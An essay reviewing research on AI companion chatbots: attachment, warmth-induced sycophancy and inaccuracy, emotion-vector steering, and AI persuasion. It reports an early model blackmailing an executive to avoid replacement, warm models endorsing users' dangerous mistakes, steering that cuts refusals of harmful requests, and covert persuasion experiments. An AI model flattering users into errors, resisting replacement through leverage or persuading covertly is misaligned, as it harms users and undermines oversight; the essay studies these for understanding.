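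The same problem affects the best-known survey of companion users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower for wellbeing on a standardised scale, a far larger difference than any effect on health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves. Overall, heavier use went with higher wellbeing, which suggests that why people use a chatbot matters more than how much they use it.

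*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". A survey taken at one time can't establish that opening up caused the change. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and confide in it, and the near-zero effects in the randomised trial make this explanation more likely, at least for the first month.

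Longer studies can detect harms that take more than four weeks to develop. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may have made them lonelier later. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used social media data to study people over two years. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the study found that companions may comfort people in the short term but draw them away from human relationships in the long term. Neither study randomly assigned anyone to a chatbot, so a divorce or a lost job could have caused both the chatbot use and the distress, but both studies cover longer periods than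 any randomised trial has.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a two-week randomised trial with 296 new university students, in which a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that relationship-seeking chatbots improve people's moods without improving their social health.

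### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Researchers don't agree on what to call these bonds. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reserves the word "dependence" for cases where people have lost some control over their use or that use is damaging their lives. Kirk and colleagues measured neither, so the attachment and the drift towards wanting without liking that they found don't show dependence by that standard.

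"Attachment" may be too strong a word for what Kirk and colleagues measured. Harvard's D3 Institute lists four behavioural signs of attachment, and the study asked directly about only one, distress at separation, with a single question. Its questions about reliance included whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions, which is close to another sign, the urge to stay close to the attachment figure. But people can feel a little sad when a television series ends without being attached to it as a child is to a parent.

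Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a scoping review, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Five of them used addiction measures even though they were studying something closer to attachment. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who gets irritable when her coding assistant is offline might score as dependent on such a scale, although she has no feelings for it.

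Some people describe their chatbot use in ways that sound like addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people wrote about their own compulsive use. The writers reported relapses and conflicts with the rest of their lives, much as people with other behavioural addictions do. Nobody diagnosed them, and the study can't show how common such use is because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. It suggests, though, that warmth is only one of the things that can keep people using a chatbot. Shen and colleagues distinguish users who treat the chatbot as a companion from those who escape into role-play and those who fall into endless questioning. This last group may not need any affection from the chatbot to keep going.

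## Does added warmth change what the chatbot says as well as how it says it?

Making a chatbot warmer often makes it more likely to agree with a user who is wrong, and sometimes makes its answers less accurate in general. The most detailed evidence comes from training chatbots to be warmer. The evidence from steering is more limited but mostly agrees. These side effects vary between models and methods, and a few experiments have reduced them without making the chatbot cold.

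### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to be warmer, rather than steering them at inference time. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. For the training data, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same.

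The original and warm models answered the same questions: 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise on these plain questions was 7.4 points, below the "10 to 30" points given in the paper's abstract.

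In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack answer that this is a hoax. A warm model instead called coughing "an interesting response" and added that it can sometimes bring relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question. The added sentence expressed a feeling, an attitude towards the chatbot or a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

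| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate calculation, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, but sadness widened it by 60 per cent. One possible reason is that people tell white lies to friends who are struggling, and models learn from what people write. Another is that the people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness.

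The researchers took the added sentences from a fixed set they had written, and real users may rarely combine a feeling, a mistake and a factual question in one message. They probably do so more often in companion or mental-health apps than elsewhere.

### Was it the warmth or the training?

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of conditions. In the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where this test did not include GPT-4o, the difference was significant in about 90 per cent. System prompts that asked for warmth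 also raised error rates, but less, and less consistently.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reached a different conclusion using a different control. They trained three small open-weight models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. On common misconceptions, for example, Llama's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set of replies. On medical exam questions, the two versions of each model scored within 0.01 of each other. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between conversational training data and exam-style questions.

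Both results may be right. Cold replies are direct and concise, which may have protected accuracy in a way that unaltered replies did not. Most of Shi and colleagues' scores also come from plain questions, where Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller effects than with sad or mistaken users. In Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, Llama sided with the user in 96 per cent of cases before any training, so warmth could raise that rate only slightly.

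A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives clearer evidence of warmth's effect, because its smaller training set of 4,803 examples resembled the test questions and so largely removed the mismatch. With warm replies throughout, Llama's scores on maths and misconceptions barely changed. But its score fell from 0.50 to 0.27 on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. The other two models' honesty scores also fell, from 0.31 to 0.22 and from 0.68 to 0.55. So warmth can make a model less honest under pressure even when its knowledge is intact.

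### Agreement rises with the steering strength

In Kirk and colleagues' benchmark tests, the steered Llama's sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5, while most other abilities held steady at moderate strengths. The score rose by an average of about 17 points per unit of strength. If the rise were linear, increasing the strength from 0 to 0.5, where people became most attached, would add about 9 points.

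As with other results from this vector, warmth alone may not explain the rise. The relationship-seeking replies in its training data may have agreed with users more often than the cold ones did. If so, the vector would reflect agreement as well as warmth.

Researchers can test this more narrowly with vectors for single emotions. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic linked the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors to sycophancy in Claude, and found that suppressing positive emotion made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The post also describes similar tests on two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B.

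The researchers built a positive direction from the vectors for happy, loving and proud. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 100 prompts in which the user had, for example, a delusion, a bad business idea or a pseudoscientific theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply endorsed the mistake and whether it sounded warm, neutral or harsh. Without steering, Qwen endorsed about 20 per cent of the mistakes and Gemma about 17 per cent. Adding the positive direction made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Subtracting it made Qwen harsher but never Gemma, so a model can become less sycophantic without becoming harsher.

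Emotion vectors can also change behaviour unrelated to agreement. Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Steering towards calm lowered that rate, while steering towards desperation or reducing the "nervous" vector raised it. A deployer might well reduce nervousness to make a chatbot sound more reassuring. The released model rarely blackmails anyone, and a companion app would offer it few opportunities, but the result shows that a vector's side effects are hard to predict from its name.

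### Excitement, refusals and the first words of a reply

Steering can also make a model refuse more or fewer requests, including requests it should refuse. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) traced this to valence and arousal, the pleasantness and intensity of an emotion. They made vectors for 27 emotions, asked the model to rate each emotion on both dimensions, and found the two directions in its activations that best matched the ratings. They then steered the model along each direction separately.

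Higher arousal made the models comply more. An 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 86.5 per cent of harmful requests without steering, 59.5 per cent at an arousal strength of +0.30 and 93.5 per cent at −0.30. On a set of political questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 78 per cent of the time without steering, 84 per cent at +0.30 and 61 per cent at −0.30. On a test designed to catch unnecessary refusals, an arousal strength of −0.45 raised the refusal rate from 8 to 86 per cent, although much of the model's output was abnormal at that strength.

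The effects of valence were less consistent. Steering towards pleasantness reduced sycophancy on one set of opinion questions, from 97 to 85 per cent, which doesn't fit the results for happy, loving and proud. The link between "calm" and sycophancy in Claude also doesn't fit the finding that low arousal reduces sycophancy. A soothing chatbot and a bubbly one may both seem warm but have different side effects, so a deployer would need to test the specific vector on the model it will be used with.

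Sun and colleagues explain the effect on refusals through word probabilities. After the last layer, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying its activations h by that token's own list of numbers u, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If the software adds a steering direction w at strength α just before this step, the score becomes:

(h + αw) · u = h · u + α(w · u)

The steering therefore raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way as w and lowers the scores of those that point the opposite way. The team found that tokens typical of refusals, such as "can't", lie slightly towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side, while those typical of compliance, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie more towards the pleasant side. The opening words matter because a model that starts with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse.

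At an arousal strength of +0.10, the odds of a reply starting with a refusal word rather than a compliance word fell to about a ninth of what they had been. If refusal words had been 10,000 times as likely as compliance words for a given request, they would still be over 1,000 times as likely, but if they had been only five times as likely, compliance words would become more likely. This would explain why the overall refusal rate fell by only four points at that strength, and it suggests that light steering mainly affects borderline requests.

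To check that these words matter, the researchers froze the model's scores for 21 typical refusal and compliance tokens as it wrote. Without any steering, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 to 26 per cent, whereas freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. The evidence that steering works mainly through these words is weaker. With them frozen, lowering arousal was still associated with a higher refusal rate, 44 per cent instead of 26. The explanation also fits sycophancy less well, because those tests were multiple-choice and the model didn't need to open with "Yes" or "I can't". Sun and colleagues accept that steering may work in other ways too.

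By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did, so warmth can increase errors without weakening refusals.

### Political answers

Emotional steering can also alter a chatbot's answers about politics. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave steered models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views on specific policies with the parties' positions. In Mistral-7B, pleasant emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and unpleasant ones moved them to the right. But the ranking of parties that best matched the model's answers stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

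This model might therefore answer a question about rent control differently depending on its emotional setting, and an auditor who checked only the party ranking would miss the difference. But the result comes from one small model. The team also tested Qwen and Gemma models, which gave fixed answers to 89 and 95 per cent of the policy statements, so steering could change few of their answers.

### What this could mean in one conversation

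Suppose a mental-health company steers its chatbot towards warmth because users complained that it was curt. A man then writes to it that he feels worthless for needing antidepressants. He has felt better for two weeks and thinks it would be safe to stop taking them tonight.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is tired of his antidepressants and plans to stop taking them. Without steering, the chatbot might reply that it makes sense to be tired of them, but that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and bring the depression back, so he should speak to his doctor before changing the dose. With steering, it might say that it is proud of his progress, that he knows his own body best, and that he should be gentle with himself tonight. The second reply sounds kinder but leaves out the warning. It may make him more confident in a dangerous plan, even though nobody at the company meant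 to persuade him of anything.

His message combines sadness with a mistaken belief. Suppose the chatbot normally mishandles 20 of every 100 such messages. If warmth added the 12 percentage points that Ibrahim and colleagues found for mistaken beliefs expressed with emotion, it would mishandle 32. The 12-point figure comes from models trained to be warm and tested on factual questions, and nobody has published an equivalent for steered models advising people in distress.

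The company could easily miss the problem. Scores on most standard tests barely changed in the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues. User ratings might not reveal it either, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found relationship-seeking chatbots just as helpful as cold ones. To find it, the company would have to test the chatbot with messages from users who are both upset and wrong.

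### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

A deployer can limit the damage by using warmth only where it helps. Shi and colleagues trained another version of each model on replies whose tone depended on the subject: warm for emotional support, professional for medicine and safety, direct for maths and law, and firm on examples likely to elicit flattery. These models scored higher for honesty than the ones trained to be warm throughout (0.42 against 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 against 0.22 for Qwen and 0.62 against 0.55 for DeepSeek). But Llama still sided with the user in about 90 per cent of the sycophancy tests, and its coding score dropped from 0.43 to 0.32.

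Prompts can be selective in the same way. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on general knowledge fell from 0.73 to 0.62. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones produced the best general-knowledge score of the eight prompts tested. But the man's message about his antidepressants is both emotional and medical, so a rule that picks a tone by subject doesn't determine which tone to use with him.

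The effect also depends on the model. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), researchers prompted 13 open-weight models to play more and less agreeable characters. The more agreeable characters were considerably more sycophantic in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in some other models they were no more sycophantic, or were less so. The researchers recommend that prompts for supportive characters also tell the model to put accuracy first.

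Steering may be able to separate warmth from flattery more directly. The team behind *The Geometry of Yes* suspected that positive emotions make models sycophantic because they contain an element of people-pleasing. They made a people-pleasing vector c and removed the part of it that pointed in the same direction as positive emotion, p:

c′ = c − (c · p)p

For example, if p is (1, 0) and c is (0.8, 0.6), the shared part is (0.8, 0) and c′ is (0, 0.6). Steering Qwen with the full vector c raised sycophancy to about 80 per cent. Steering with c′ resulted in about 18 per cent, slightly below the level without steering, and the replies stayed warm. So the shared part seems to cause the sycophancy, the opposite of what the team expected. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a chatbot warm, but the team doesn't report that c′ makes a model warmer.

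A deployer could also add warmth and then subtract a separate vector for sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested this kind of correction by having users take each side of the same question in turn. On matters of opinion, steering against sycophancy cut the model's agreement with one side by 92 per cent and with the other by 75 per cent. It also cut agreement with correct statements of fact by 20 per cent. The vector had captured disagreement in general, so a deployer who makes this correction also has to check that the chatbot still agrees with users who are right.

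## Does an emotional or warm manner make AI more persuasive?

Chatbots can persuade people, and emotional content sometimes helps. There is little evidence that a warm manner does, and the largest trial of a steered chatbot has no reported results on whether steering changed anyone's opinions.

Persuasion, emotional content and a warm manner can occur separately. A chatbot can persuade by listing forty facts in a flat tone. It can tell an emotional story about a child pulled from rubble while being brisk with the user, or warmly praise every question in a conversation about flood barriers. Steering vectors for warmth and relationship-seeking mainly change the chatbot's manner. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) lists deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities in the UK AI Security Institute's testing.

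### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence on persuading people to act comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant chatted by text with the AI or a canvasser, or, as a control, chatted about an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

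Participants also rated their conversation partner on seven mechanisms that might lead people to give, one of which was emotional activation. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, so the ratings don't show whether emotion in particular helped to raise the money. The researchers caution that someone who comes away convinced may simply rate the whole conversation highly. They had also told the AI to use only one of the seven mechanisms, facts about what a donation achieves, yet its biggest lead (15 points) was on getting people to plan how they would act.

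In the same team's experiments on opinions, participants discussed a UK policy with an AI or a human and rated their agreement before and after. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with an unrelated chat. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes similar results from experiments in four countries, where chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more.

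Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI was more persuasive than human debaters because it wrote more, with messages averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. They tested this by making it write short messages at human speed. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive, no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims, so claims didn't have to be true to persuade.

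Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one, but it persuaded them less. They also felt less understood by it, by 6.8 points, and enjoyed the conversation less, so the experiment doesn't rule out some contribution from rapport. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned fell the most, by nearly 12 points each.

In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and people who tell stories may differ in other ways from people who cite figures.

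### Does emotional content help?

Researchers have to assign emotion at random to find out whether it persuades. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), did this with petitions. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes on average. The chatbot tried to persuade some of them to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, and had a neutral chat with the rest. Signing took more effort than ticking a box in a survey, because people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

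The second experiment compared eight strategies for the chatbot. One was to stir people's emotions. Four others were to help people plan how they would sign, build up from small commitments, appeal to people's sense of who they are, and bring up the regret they might feel later. Two relied on information, either about the issue or about the difference a signature makes. The last gave the chatbot all seven of these strategies and let it choose among them as it went along.

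All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy raised it most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by planning at 21.2 and small commitments at 20.6. Information about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points. The emotional strategy ranked between small commitments and information, so it beat information by at most 4.4 points, a modest advantage compared with the effect of information alone.

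Giving people information about the issue was the weakest strategy for getting signatures but among the strongest for raising support for the petition, while some of the other strategies didn't clearly change support at all. Across the conditions in each experiment, how much a conversation changed people's minds didn't correlate significantly with how much it got them to sign. So a finding about opinions is weak evidence of whether someone will follow a chatbot's suggestion, which is what the operator of a companion app would care about.

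Providing information also worked best in earlier experiments on political opinions, according to both of the 2026 papers above. The UK AI Security Institute describes three such experiments, in which 19 language models argued for 707 positions using one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing. None of this means that emotion never works. A storytelling prompt and a facts prompt also produce different numbers of claims, and if claims account for most of the persuasion, a story leaves less room for them.

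Emotion might also work by making people less critical. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short arguments with a known logical flaw and had language models write 800 versions that were more emotional. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The emotional version adds an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them dart around. Three people read each argument, said which fallacy it contained, if any, and rated how convincing it was.

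Readers were worse at identifying the fallacies in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. Much of the difficulty was in naming the right fallacy, since the share of arguments that readers recognised as flawed fell only from 91 to 86 per cent. Loaded words and personal stories reduced readers' performance about equally on average, and vivid images reduced it less.

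The emotional versions were 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, which is almost no difference. This may be because the arguments were weak. They came from teaching materials on logical fallacies, and their average rating was 1.67 out of 5. A little emotion may help more when an argument is already nearly convincing.

Chen and colleagues also asked readers which emotion they felt most strongly, and about half the answers were "none". Readers who felt fear or sadness were worse at spotting fallacies (0.28 and 0.34) than those who felt nothing in particular (0.44), though the difference for sadness just missed statistical significance. Those who felt enjoyment scored 0.53. Readers who felt any of these three emotions gave higher ratings for convincingness. The study did not assign emotions to readers, so it cannot show that the emotions caused these differences. Readers may instead have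 been frightened because they missed the flaw in a frightening argument. If the emotions did cause the differences, a chatbot that saddens or frightens its users would weaken their judgement more than a cheerful one would.

The subject of the argument matters too. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had GPT-4o make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their content. People then compared each version with another argument for the same position. The change in emotion didn't alter which argument they found more convincing in 54 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the arguments.

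When emotion mattered in parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30 per cent of cases and helped in 14 per cent. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics often call for factual evidence. Someone who asks a companion app about a loan or a rash may react the same way, although the study's participants read a stranger's argument rather than advice from a chatbot they knew.

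### Does a warm manner help?

*Personalized to Persuade*, by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), tested a warm manner directly and found that it made a chatbot less persuasive. The 407 participants read about a fictional city considering flood barriers. An expert panel had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and afterward made the decision and the rating again.

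The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but was neutral with some participants and warm with others. It also tied its explanations to some participants' work, studies or hobbies. The neutral assistant without these personal references lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone reduced this effect by 7.2 points, and personal references alone reduced it by 7.1. An assistant that combined the two lowered confidence about as much as one that used neither.

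The assistant's style affected people's choices less than their confidence. Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between the four versions. This suggests that warmth made no difference to the decision, and a company that wants users to do something would care more about that result than about a few points of confidence.

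"Warmth" here meant greetings, praise and emojis. Every warm answer opened with one of three fixed greetings similar to "Great question", so someone who asked five questions was praised five times. This is very different from a chatbot that remembers a user's sister and says it was worried about her. Yazan and colleagues suspect that the praise made people notice an attempt to persuade them, and that the emojis made the assistant seem less competent. The effect of warmth was also no longer significant once they accounted for the length and readability of the answers. But the warm style had changed both, so we can't tell from this check whether the warmth or the wording was responsible.

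The data on trust fit the idea that competence matters more than affection. People moved further from the experts if they trusted the assistant's competence, and less far if they trusted it emotionally. I would be cautious about this contrast, because the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated and their separate effects are therefore hard to estimate.

Earlier research gave more support to the idea that warmth persuades. Yazan and colleagues cite work in which people who perceived a persuasive chatbot as warm donated more to charity, and other work in which warmth led people to accept an AI's answers mainly when they were unsure. Causation in the donation finding could run either way, since people who have decided to give may think better of whoever asked them. The finding about uncertainty may matter more for companion apps, whose users often ask about things with no clear answer, such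 as whether to forgive someone. Participants in the flood-barrier experiment had nothing at stake.

Another difficulty is that ordinary chatbots are already warm. Participants rated even the neutral assistant at 4.5 out of 7 for warmth. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five language models and labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. Without being told to persuade, the models used encouragement in 53 per cent of their turns about mental health, compared with 20 per cent overall. The labels are so broad that nearly every reply contained at least one technique, and the study didn't measure effects on people. Still, a mental-health chatbot already gives a good deal of encouragement, so a deployer who adds warmth may not achieve much.

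A chatbot doesn't have to be unusually likeable to change someone's mind. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements and other scenarios with one that didn't. Only the persuading chatbot changed their judgements, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and were unaware of the persuasion attempt. The study doesn't show whether a more likeable chatbot would have been more persuasive.

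### What do the steering experiments show?

A steering vector for warmth changes a chatbot's manner without giving it anything to argue for. A company that wanted the chatbot to sell a subscription or promote a policy would still have to supply that aim through a prompt or training.

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving models various persona traits, some related to persuasion and some not, led them to try to persuade users without being asked. Steering models towards these traits didn't reliably have this effect, but fine-tuning them to show the same traits did. Fine-tuning on persuasive texts about harmless topics also made a model more inclined to persuade people on harmful ones. The study measured how often models tried to persuade, so its results don't show whether steering makes a model more persuasive when its deployer tells it to persuade.

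Kirk and colleagues collected data that could show whether warmth makes AI more persuasive. In the political half of their month-long trial, about 200 participants at each steering strength rated their support for a policy before and after each conversation. If warmth persuades, support should rise more per conversation at higher steering strengths. The paper reports how much people liked the chatbots and how attached they became, but not how much their opinions changed at each strength.

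The same participants did weekly tasks meant to measure influence. In conversations with the chatbot, they discussed moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. Continuing with the study is close to what a company wants from a customer who is thinking of cancelling. Kirk and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and left the results for a separate paper.

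Their closest published result to a measure of compliance is that people relied slightly more on relationship-seeking chatbots. The reliance score was based on two questions, one about whether people had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, and the other about wanting to talk between sessions. Some of the difference may therefore reflect wanting company. Acting on advice is also often sensible, and the first question didn't separate good advice from bad.

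The effect on opinions could plausibly go either way. People felt better understood by the relationship-seeking chatbots, which might make them more open to the chatbots' arguments. But the same vector makes the model more sycophantic, and a chatbot that readily agrees with its users is less likely to change their minds. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on opinions was concentrated among those who didn't. A warm, agreeable chatbot might therefore be better at getting supporters to act than at persuading opponents, though no experiment has tested this.

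### Would attachment make persuasion stronger over time?

Most of these experiments involve one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, after four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about giving. A companion app, by contrast, could repeat its message every evening to users who know the app well.

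In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated persuasion by a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. The 3,160 participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

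Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot persuaded people less than the open one partly because it rarely had a chance to make its argument. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. But this can't explain the whole gap. Being given the covert version raised the share of people who heard its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives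 an effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard it, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on the subject in a conversation, against 212 in the open one, which left little room for the facts that seem to account for most of the persuasion.

The experiment's closest evidence on whether attachment would have changed this is a comparison between people who trusted the chatbot before the covert phase and people who didn't. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among those who trusted it and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, the larger effect is a sixth of that of one open conversation. Trusting an assistant to plan a trip is also different from being attached to it, which Kirk and colleagues measured as feeling sad when a conversation ends.

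A companion has advantages that this chatbot lacked. Its user already talks to it about her own life, which may be what the company wants to influence, so it wouldn't have to wait for her to mention economics. If the company wants to sell her more conversation, that subject is always close to what they are discussing. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. It is an open question whether someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year has that kind of relationship with it.

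Knowing the user well may not make a chatbot much more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the user reduced persuasion in the flood-barrier experiment when the assistant was neutral, and Yazan and colleagues cite a study of 77,000 people in which tailoring made no useful difference. A companion would still have plenty of material for tailoring, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort sharing personal thoughts with their chatbots at 68 out of 100 on average.

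Warmth may matter most for getting people to stay and listen before any persuasion begins. In the petition experiments, the choice of strategy made so little difference that Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle to persuading people with AI may be getting them to engage at all. Their participants were paid for their attention. Users of companion apps talk for long stretches without being paid, so a company could hold the kind of open conversation that moved opinions by 21 points in Velez and colleagues' experiment. A warm manner could then increase persuasion even if it made no single argument more convincing. The least supported step in this argument is that warmth makes people talk for longer, which Kirk and colleagues' fixed sessions couldn't test. Emotional farewells delay people from leaving, but only by a minute or so.

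A company that used its audience this way could also lose users. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people who had the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than other participants to think their chatbot was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although it had raised the subject with most of them only a few times in eight weeks.

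## Would it be enough to tell users that the warmth is tuned?

Telling users that the warmth is tuned would probably not be enough, though telling them what it is for could help. People resist a chatbot's arguments more once they learn what it is meant to achieve, but just labeling it as an AI makes almost no difference. No one seems to have tested a notice about warmth itself. Whether such a notice could be enough even in principle depends on what makes an influence manipulative, which philosophers disagree about.

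### Is manipulation always hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have tempted her, but she knew what they were doing and could take it into account. Other friends, who want her to stay sober, post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. According to Susser and colleagues, only the second group manipulated her, because their influence was hidden, even though they led her to the choice she thinks is better.

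On this account, influence isn't manipulative if the person is aware of it, and she can be aware of it without knowing how it works. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to put him off smoking, without knowing any psychology. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden, because he wouldn't know its real purpose. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's user needs to know what the company wants the warmth to achieve, but not how vectors and layers produce it.

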